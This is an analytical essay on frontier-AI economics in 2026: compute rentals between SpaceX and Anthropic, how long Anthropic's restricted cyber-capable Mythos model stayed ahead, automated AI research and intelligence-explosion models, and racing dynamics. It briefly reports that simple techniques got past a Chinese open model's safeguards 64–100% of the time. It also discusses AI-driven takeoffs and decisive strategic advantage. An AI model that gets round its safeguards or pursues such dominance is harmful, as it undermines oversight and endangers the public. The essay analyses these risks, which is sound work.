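Buying hardware early doesn't guarantee that a company can train on it, either. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, merged with xAI in February 2026 and planned to train its most advanced models across three data-centre sites at once. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that network delays and mismatched chips hindered this plan. Colossus 1 was more than ten miles from the other two sites and mixed several generations of Nvidia chips, according to a fuller Chinese account of the same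 report, *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释* (卜). When thousands of chips work on one model, they must constantly exchange results, so the fast ones wait for the slowest.

SpaceX rented the site out instead. In May 2026 Anthropic took all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of power, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). In a filing that Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX told investors that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and 2, and that either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Google followed in June. It is paying $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 chips and related equipment, and the two deals together are worth more than $70 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Musk says Google is interested in renting more computing capacity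 from SpaceX* (2026). Reflection AI, a much smaller developer, agreed to pay $150 million a month, according to Constantin's *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (2026).

At those rates, about 12 days of Anthropic's rent covers the estimated cost of training Grok 4. Google's rent is more than $11 per chip per hour. Epoch AI used about $2 per hour for an H100 when it estimated Grok 4's cost, although Google is probably getting newer chips and its price includes other equipment. In 2026, SpaceX seems to have valued scarce chips more for renting out than for training more versions of Grok.

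*Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) records Musk's explanation that xAI could lease out Colossus 1 because it had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Musk also reserved the right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. His explanation is less embarrassing than Bloomberg's, but the two are compatible, since the problems at Colossus 1 would have been a reason to move. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) attributes the deal to a real shortage of compute, a real talent for building data centres and the wish for impressive revenue before SpaceX sold shares to the public.

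xAI was also short of people. Its pretraining team shrank from more than 20 to fewer than five in the year to mid-May 2026, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026), which also reports the accidental deletion of important training data. By November the *New York Times* was reporting that SpaceX earned billions from the companies it hoped to beat, a story summarised by Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*. Musk had reportedly renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026).

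SpaceX is still developing its own models. It was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 in May, and in November it announced investments of more than $74 billion in two more sites, in Texas and Arizona. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold. It didn't have enough chips to serve all its customers, so it went to a competitor for more.

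## Claude Mythos: what being first was worth

On 7 April 2026, a month before it rented Colossus 1, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. The model was so good at exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to let them secure their systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use through this programme, called Project Glasswing. The company has since published its accounts, so we can roughly compare how long its lead lasted with how much money the lead could have brought in.

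### What Mythos did first

To break into a computer system, someone has to find a flaw in its software and then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so the jump is clear but its size is uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, was two to three months ahead of the trend.

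It is less clear whether Mythos was also much better at finding flaws. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Glasswing also paid for an enormous amount of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, one of the world's most heavily checked pieces of software, received one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at this work. Mythos probably raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious, which saves human experts a lot of time.

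The blogger Zvi argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos fitted the existing trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed. Zvi thought the real change was that developers could make models larger again. If so, Mythos is better evidence than the big training runs of 2025 that more compute produces valuable new skills. Outsiders can't check this without knowing how much compute Anthropic used.

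### How long the lead lasted

OpenAI was close behind from the start. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for a small group of companies. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found Mythos Preview a step up from earlier models. AISI then found GPT-5.5 to be at a similar level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. That result came on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, and Willison (2026) noted the important difference that anyone could already use GPT-5.5.

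Anthropic built the first model of this kind, but OpenAI was first to sell one to the public. Anthropic did not do so until 9 June, when it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

The 23-day figure understates Anthropic's technical lead, because the version of Mythos Preview that appeared to match GPT-5.5 was an early one. Anthropic gave Glasswing participants a stronger version, which AISI tested on simulated company networks. It completed "The Last Ones", an attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

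Epoch AI's trend gives a rough idea of how long OpenAI needed to catch up with the stronger version. In early April, Mythos Preview had reached the level that the trend predicted for early November. In late April, GPT-5.5 had reached the level predicted for late June or July. If OpenAI then improved at the trend rate, it would have caught up in August or early September, four to five months after Anthropic's announcement. The confidence intervals for the two models overlap, so this estimate could be far wrong.

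The first open-weight model to come close arrived at about the same time. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would withhold the parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". In its tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

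| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the Mythos announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to selected organisations | 0 |
| 30 April | GPT-5.5, already on general sale, performs at a similar level in British tests | 23 |
| 9 June | Anthropic puts Claude Fable 5 on general sale | 63 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 129 |
| Late August | End of Z.ai's two-week delay before releasing the parameters | about 143 |

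GLM-5.3 came close but may not have caught up completely. The security research firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it still trailed the leaders. Barry's estimate that open models were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity also implies a longer lead than the table does. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning people about a competitor's safeguards, but admitting that the competitor had caught up was poor advertising for its own models.

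Z.ai seems to have followed Mythos cheaply. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, released in June, and got all the improvement from further post-training. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found GLM-5.2 roughly level with Anthropic models from before Mythos. AISI had warned that this did not show whether open models would reproduce the latest jump. Within weeks, Z.ai had reproduced much of it without a new pretraining run. It has not said what the extra training cost.

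Glasswing gave defenders nearly five months before the parameters of a comparable model were free to download, and according to Fasano and colleagues, participants used the programme to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Most of that benefit went to people other than Anthropic. The value of the head start is disputed. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's parameters had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had changed so little. A wave of serious flaws and reported hacks followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" understated the expensive changes the software industry faced.

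### A record that lasted about a week

By November the two leading companies were even closer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch AI reported in its 11 November newsletter that the model had scored a record 174 on its general index of capabilities. The previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had scored 169. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equaled about four months of normal progress.

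On 17 November Epoch AI reported, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that OpenAI's new model roughly tied Fable 5.2, which had come out eight days earlier. By comparison, GPT-4 had stayed ahead for nine months to a year, and DeepSeek had taken 130 days to release a rival to o1.

Training a frontier model takes much longer than eight days, so OpenAI must have been building GPT-6.2 Astra while Anthropic was building Fable 5.2. The same is true of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. A lead this short mainly shows which company happened to finish first, not how long copying takes. A company that started only in November would have been much further behind. OpenAI kept up by spending continuously, which is a reason to keep investing but a poor reason to panic about being second.

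The lead on individual tests has changed too. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had yet built. Anthropic had led in this kind of task eight months earlier.

### From spare compute to shortage

The treasure argument assumes that developers have compute they could use but haven't. There was plenty of it in 2020, but by the spring of 2026 the leading developers were running out of chips, and a developer who wanted a much bigger training run usually had to take chips away from paying customers.

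The main cause was agents, AI systems that work through long tasks on their own instead of stopping after one answer as a chatbot does. According to Second Thoughts, one request to an agent can keep a model busy for hours, and a software engineer running many agents can easily use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year.

Some arithmetic shows how quickly this adds up. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about $2 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per token. Suppose a million programmers each use 10 million tokens a day. Together they use

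$$10^{6} \times 10^{7} \times (2 \times 10^{11}) = 2 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP per day}$$

At that rate, it takes 250 days to match the compute xAI used to train Grok 4. With ten million programmers, it takes 25 days. The developer pays for the training run once, but the cost of serving customers rises with every new customer and every longer task.

Data centres couldn't keep up with growth like Anthropic's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's stock of compute had been growing about fourfold a year, or about 40% a quarter. If Anthropic's compute grew at a similar rate, it grew much more slowly than its revenue.

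Both companies had to ration computing capacity. OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, to free chips for other work, as Albergotti reported in April. Anthropic's service often failed, and its attempts to save capacity accidentally made Claude Code, its programming tool, worse at least three times, according to Second Thoughts.

Other companies were using the rest of the world's AI chips, so the leaders had to outbid them. Epoch AI estimates that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30% by May, whereas in a normal year chips become about 30% more cost-effective. Chips that a company had bought or leased early were therefore gaining value, while rivals were about to match any model it had trained early.

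The shortage also limits what a better model can earn. When a developer's chips are all busy, a breakthrough brings in more requests than the developer can serve. It can raise prices, restrict heavy users or drop less profitable products, but it can't sell to everyone who wants to buy. Restricting Mythos therefore probably cost Anthropic less than it would have in 2024, because Anthropic could earn money from the chips in other ways.

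### Who was paid

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Fortune reported these figures from the company's regulatory filing in a November article, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue grew about 144% in the second quarter and about 47% in the third, which implies about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Epoch AI reported the compute spending.

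| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Compute spending | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | about $4.7 billion | about $3 billion | 64% |
| Second | about $11.6 billion | about $6 billion | 52% |
| Third | $17 billion | nearly $10 billion | almost 60% |

The compute figures come from separate reports, and the last one includes other infrastructure, so the shares are approximate. They are still consistent with Anthropic's profits. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term compute contracts. Its rent to SpaceX alone is $3.75 billion a quarter.

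Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can exchange for shares. Such charges usually arise when a company becomes more valuable, because the shares are then worth more. The operating loss is a better guide to how the business was doing.

Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The commitments make sense only if Anthropic expects to keep growing fast, and with them it has already bet heavily on models it hasn't designed.

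The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute during 2026, three times its 2025 spending. The revenue comparison slightly favors Anthropic, because Anthropic counts sales made through partners in full and OpenAI's standard figures do not.

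Nvidia did far better than either Anthropic or OpenAI. On 17 November it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. About 93% of the revenue came from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia's profit for one quarter was about 2.4 times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Much of that money came from other customers, and Anthropic also relies heavily on chips that Amazon and Google design. Still, Nvidia, which sells chips to all the competitors, is the strongest candidate for the company that has kept the gains from the race so far.

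### An auction in which everyone pays

Economists have a model, the all-pay auction, in which competitors do badly and their supplier does well. Every bidder pays, but only the highest bidder gets the prize.

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth $10 billion. One spends $4 billion, and the other wins by spending $5 billion. The winner comes out $5 billion ahead, and the loser is out $4 billion. The loser would have done better to spend slightly more than $5 billion, but then its rival would have wanted to spend more too. Neither can therefore settle on a fixed amount that the other couldn't exploit.

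The equilibrium is for each developer to choose a bid at random, with every amount from zero to $10 billion equally likely. A bid of $b$ billion then wins with probability $b/10$, and its expected profit is

$$10 \times \frac{b}{10} - b = 0$$

Every bid breaks even on average. Each developer spends an average of $5 billion, so their combined spending averages the full value of the prize, and all the benefit goes to whoever collects the bids. In half of these contests, the developers together spend more than the prize is worth.

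AI development fits this model in some ways. If a competitor's model turns out better, a developer can't recover the electricity and chip time it used for training, as Meta found with Behemoth. Each company also has reason to spend more when it expects its rivals to spend more. A large part of that spending goes to Nvidia, as bids go to an auctioneer.

But several developers earn money at once, and a company that knows second place pays well should spend much less on trying to come first. Suppose the winner gets $6 billion and the runner-up gets $4 billion. Each developer can count on at least $4 billion, so they compete only for the extra $2 billion. Each bid now ranges from zero to $2 billion, and the two bids add up to $2 billion on average, instead of $10 billion. Each developer keeps an average profit of $4 billion.

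In the third quarter OpenAI's revenue was about 59% of Anthropic's, so second place in that market evidently brought in plenty of revenue, but it did not bring in profit. One reason is that a developer has to spend billions to offer a competitive model, before it spends anything extra on being ahead. Another is that both companies were paying for growth they expected later. We therefore can't tell from their losses alone whether they were overspending in an all-pay auction or making ordinary investments that hadn't paid off yet.

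Unlike an auction, AI development also has no end point. OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken each other, and Second Thoughts expected this to continue. At the end of November, Anthropic postponed its next large pretraining run by at least six weeks, which suggests it did not think the contest was about to end for good.

The highest bidder doesn't always win, either. xAI trained the largest known model and was soon overtaken, but it could recover some of the money by renting out its chips. Developers who buy general-purpose hardware therefore risk less than bidders in a true all-pay auction. Those who sign fixed contracts for someone else's chips risk more, especially if rental prices fall.

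### Where the profit might settle

If several developers can build nearly the same model, customers could in principle switch to the cheapest, and competition would push prices towards the cost of running the model. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in March 2026 that agents would prevent this. An agent needs a harness, the software that gives a model tools and guides it through a long task. Thompson thought profits go to companies that join parts of a product in ways competitors can't easily match, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were doing this by developing their models and harnesses together. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had impressed people largely because Claude Code changed at the same time.

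By September Thompson was less sure. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) describes building a harness as a personal project, which Thompson found very difficult but possible. One of Thompson's favourite examples also no longer held. Microsoft had based an important business product on Anthropic's Claude Cowork, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Thompson that this was temporary. Microsoft was using a single harness of its own, in which it could switch between Anthropic's models, OpenAI's, its own, and open-weight models that customers had adapted.

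Nadella has an interest in making models interchangeable, because Microsoft would then own the part customers depend on. But developers will find it hard to overcharge a large customer that can easily swap models. If other companies follow Microsoft, the first developer to reach a capability will have less time to profit from it.

Judging by prices, most paying customers do not yet seem to treat models as interchangeable. AISI compared the cost of using two models on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. At the developers' advertised prices, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek's V4-Pro at $0.28. If customers had cared only about tasks like these, Anthropic could hardly have earned $17 billion in a quarter. They must also have been paying for help with harder tasks, better tools, trust or convenience.

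Customers can switch more easily between the two leaders. When OpenAI improved Codex, its programming agent, and released GPT-5.5, many insiders who had preferred Claude for coding went back to OpenAI within a few months, according to Second Thoughts. So combining a model with a good harness seems to protect a company better from cheap followers than from an equally well-funded rival. Even on Thompson's original view, profit comes from continually improving a product, and a company that trains the best model first could still lose if it neglects its tools.

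### Was it worth spending first?

The spend-now-or-wait test compares the profit from being ahead with the money a developer would have saved by waiting. The accounts allow only a rough version for Mythos. If a model gives Anthropic a three-month lead and the cost of matching it falls fourfold a year, waiting three months would have saved 29% of the cost. The table also assumes that half of each extra dollar of revenue is left after paying to run the model. It shows how much of Anthropic's $17 billion third-quarter revenue would have needed to come from being ahead for the spending to break even, excluding any advantage that outlasts the lead.

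| Cost of being first | Saved by waiting three months | Share of quarterly revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.29 billion | 3% |
| $3 billion | $0.88 billion | 10% |
| $10 billion | $2.9 billion | 34% |

If the final training run cost a billion dollars or so, the test is easy to pass. A company whose revenue grew by 47% in a quarter could plausibly owe 3% of its revenue to having a better model. The $10 billion row is close to everything Anthropic spent on compute in the quarter, including serving customers, so it overstates the cost of any one model. But a fair estimate would also include the failed experiments, which could move the cost from the first row towards the second.

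The chip shortage makes waiting less attractive. If better methods cut the required compute to a third each year while chip time gets 30% more expensive, total cost falls only about 2.3-fold a year, and waiting three months saves 19% instead of 29%. On the other hand, a developer short of chips has to count the revenue lost from customers it turns away during a training run as part of the run's cost.

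Mythos Preview probably failed the test in its first two months, counting only direct sales. Anthropic was giving away much of the use, and OpenAI was selling a comparable model to the public. Anthropic's enormous growth in the first quarter came before it announced Mythos, so releasing the model can't have caused it. By May its annualised revenue was reportedly near $45 billion, while Mythos was still not on general sale. That spring Anthropic was making its money from other models and good tools, which it sold to customers who wanted more than it could supply.

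Anthropic does not report what Mythos cost to train or how much profit each model makes, and nobody can observe what the company would have earned had it released the same model three months later. Some Glasswing participants may have become large customers because of the early access. OpenAI's public figures are even less complete.

The biggest unknown is what Anthropic gained from using Mythos internally. Second Thoughts noted that in the spring, only Anthropic's engineers could use the model for ordinary programming. If it helped them build the next model sooner, that advantage could have outlasted the lead over GPT-5.5 and been worth more than any sales Anthropic gave up by keeping Mythos off the market.

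## Automated AI research: whether a small lead can grow

A developer that uses its best model to help build the next one gains from being first even if it never sells that model. The strongest defence of the treasure argument rests on this. Google and Meta caught up with GPT-4 partly because OpenAI's head start did not make its researchers much faster than theirs. If AI systems do the research, the company with the best AI also has the best researchers, and a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking. In the spend-now-or-wait test, $V$ (the advantage that outlasts the lead) could then far exceed the cost of the training run.

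### The feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI could speed up AI research so much that years of advances take months or less. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper concentrates on software because a developer can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture.

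An automated workforce could be far larger than the thousands of researchers that frontier companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, although the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Having that much compute already in place is a hardware overhang in the term's older sense. But the estimate assumes that expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's models, and most of OpenAI's chips are already in use for other work.

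To see whether such a workforce would keep speeding itself up, let $A$ be the quality of AI software, roughly the amount of useful work a developer gets from a fixed stock of chips. Let $E$ be the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists often apply to innovation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate of $A$ falls over time, because people find the easy ideas first. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labour, so $E$ grows in proportion to $A$. The growth rate is then

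$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Each doubling of $A$ multiplies the pace by $2^{\lambda}$, because the workforce has doubled, and divides it by $2^{\beta}$, because the remaining ideas are harder. Progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and fades if it is smaller. Researchers usually write this condition as $r > 1$, where $r = \lambda/\beta$.

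Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill, who estimated $r$ for three areas of AI research and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1, so the data are also compatible with a loop that fades. The estimates may be too high, because compute grew rapidly over the same years and some of the gains that Ho and Whitfill credit to researchers may have come from that growth. But most such estimates leave out improvements in post-training, and including them would raise $r$.

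With the average of the central estimates, $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. This calculation starts from full automation and assumes that nothing else slows progress.

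### A three-month lead at ten times the speed

Suppose a developer automates its research three months before its closest rival, and its research immediately runs ten times faster. In those three months, the leader makes as much progress as it would normally make in 30. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, so when the rival automates its own research, it is roughly like a company with GPT-4 competing against one with GPT-5.

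In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used similar reasoning to argue that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. By "gradual" he meant something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. A 30-year lead in technology was probably enough to dominate everyone else then, so at the faster pace a lead of four months to three years might be enough. Technology companies often have leads that long. A single company can also guard its ideas better than a whole economy can, and would only have to do so for a few years.

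Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused two measures of a lead: the number of ideas the leader has and the follower lacks, and the time the follower needs to get them. When two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

The table applies this to the three-month example. Its unit is one month of progress at the ordinary rate, and zero is the follower's position on the day the leader automates.

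| Months since the leader automated | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap in ordinary progress | Follower's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 33 | 3 | 30 months | 3 months |
| 6 | 63 | 33 | 30 months | 3 months |
| 9 | 93 | 63 | 30 months | 3 months |

The gap jumps to 30 months and stays there, while the follower is never more than three months behind. If research keeps accelerating, the gap keeps growing but the delay does not, because two developers with the same compute and methods follow the same curve three months apart. With the numbers from Chan and colleagues, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as good as the follower's when the follower automates, 2.5 times as good a year after the leader automated, and about ten times as good 17 months after the leader automated.

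Sharing ideas shortens the follower's delay. Kokotajlo considered a leader that gets 90% of its new ideas from public discoveries. In the three-month example, the follower would get 27 of the leader's 30 months of progress from those same discoveries. It would then be at most about six months of ordinary progress behind, which takes 18 days to cover at ten times the ordinary speed.

Kokotajlo concluded, "My original argument was wrong," but did not rule out a decisive lead. Kokotajlo thought that doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one company to gain such a lead. When a reader asked whether the power to dominate others depends on the gap in ideas rather than the delay, Kokotajlo replied, "Maybe." If it does depend on the gap in ideas, much of the original conclusion still holds, because that gap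 does grow.

Another reader pointed out that spying and leaks depend on people and institutions, which may not speed up as much as research does. A leader could then make a lot of progress before its secrets got out. Kokotajlo agreed that this made a decisive lead more likely than in earlier periods of fast progress, but didn't know whether it was enough to offset the shrinking delay.

Other critics of the 2019 post doubted that a company could hoard its inventions at all, because it has to sell something to pay for chips, energy and other people's technology. The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that a major world power might pull far enough ahead to win a war, but did not think a company could. Anthropic's handling of Mythos suggests that a company can hoard one model for a while if it has others to sell.

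So the feedback loop turns a short delay into a large gap, but by itself it doesn't lengthen the delay. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to do something during those three months that the follower can't undo three months later, such as controlling the chips the follower needs. The treasure argument depends on this extra step even if research becomes ten times faster.

### What could hold the leader back

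Research may also speed up by less than a factor of ten. Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more. A leader with a three-month head start might therefore finish only one run before the follower automates its own research, however many ideas the leader's AI researchers have. The leader could keep improving an existing model through post-training, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, but nobody knows how much improvement that approach can yield.

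Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether research labour can make up for a shortage of chips, for example through better choice of experiments. In the paper's main model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so the loop could keep accelerating. The alternative model accounts for the fact that frontier experiments need more compute as frontier models grow. In that model, compute and labour are strong complements, so millions of extra AI researchers would achieve little without more chips.

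More efficient algorithms don't automatically solve this. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1% of the compute of a full training run. If better methods cut the compute needed for all training to a tenth, the developer can run ten times as many experiments of the old size. But if it instead trains a model that would previously have taken ten times the compute, each experiment at the new scale takes as much compute as before. One of the main open questions about the loop is therefore how large an experiment has to be, though developers already learn a lot from small runs, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla.

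*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that the simple equation combines. AI can become able to do more research tasks, or it can do the same tasks with less compute. The paper shows that a self-sustaining acceleration requires both. If AI can do half of all research tasks, even unlimited AI labour multiplies research output by only about six on the paper's assumptions, because people still have to do the other half. If AI learns to do more tasks but needs as much compute for each, the developer has to spread the same chips over more work.

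Tadepalli calculates separate returns for capability and efficiency progress, and both must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate without limit. The estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Progress accelerated without limit in 49% of the simulations, including 85% of the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress and none of the fifth with the slowest. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so the real chance could be lower.

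Rivals can also copy or steal the leader's work. Kokotajlo lists spies, hacking, leaks and defecting employees among the things that shorten a lead. Automation would make theft more rewarding because a stolen model could do AI research as well as serve as a product, though the thief would still need chips to run it. Using the best model only internally would protect the leader from distillation. A leading project may also attract more talent and investment, or lobby for rules that hold its competitors back.

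### What a prize does to the pace

Developers have to decide how hard to race before they know whether a lead will last. The economist Li Gan models that decision in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three companies go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its compute among serving customers ($i$), capability research ($x$) and safety research ($s$):

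$$i + x + s = 1$$

At full speed, a company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown with 64% for capability research and 19% for customers.

In Gan's model, capability $F$ rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

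Here $K$ is the company's total compute, so $xK$ is the compute it uses for capability research. The function $\phi(F)$ represents the feedback loop, and it rises tenfold over the takeoff period because better models are more useful for research. The exponent $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity, which Gan sets to one half. Quadrupling research compute then only doubles the pace, since $4^{1/2} = 2$. To go ten times as fast at the same level of capability, a company would need 100 times the research compute.

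The takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed. A company that cuts the share of its compute used for research from 50% to 25% takes 22.1 months, and one that stops serving customers and puts 95% of its compute into research takes 14.6 months. These differences are small partly because compute doubles every six months in the model, so a slower company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Gan's formula gives a delay of about nine months for a cut from 64% to 15%.

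The elasticity also shows how a delay can grow. A follower with half the leader's research compute works at $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 71%, of the leader's speed. If the leader takes 17 months to become ten times faster, as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, that follower takes about 24 months. If it also started three months late, it gets there ten months after the leader. This estimate roughly combines two different models, but in general the loop preserves a lead between rivals with equal compute and widens it when the follower has less. This again favors holding chips over using them first.

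Gan assumes that one company wins a commercial prize worth half of what all three companies stand to gain. In this model, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against each rival by 2.5, so a company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three were level. A three-month head start raises that chance to only about 39% by the same formula.

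These are the odds that would lead companies to put half their compute into research when racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure that comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan did not observe the odds in any market, so the model is not evidence that the prize exists, but it can show what companies do if they believe in it.

| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
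|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| A head start does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common limit that suits all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The three racing companies go too fast for two reasons. A catastrophe would ruin all of them, but each counts only its own third of the loss when deciding whether to speed up. Each also hopes to take the prize from the others, although one of them will win it at any pace. Making the prize independent of speed removes 91% of the difference in risk between racing and a common speed limit. That figure depends on which cause Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

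The second row of the table matters most for the treasure argument. If a head start is half as decisive as the companies had thought, they do best to put 8% of their compute into research instead of 50%. Overestimating the prize is therefore enough to cause a dangerous race, even if the prize turns out to be small. Gan also finds that companies would slow to the pace of the common limit if they all published their capability findings immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep many findings secret.

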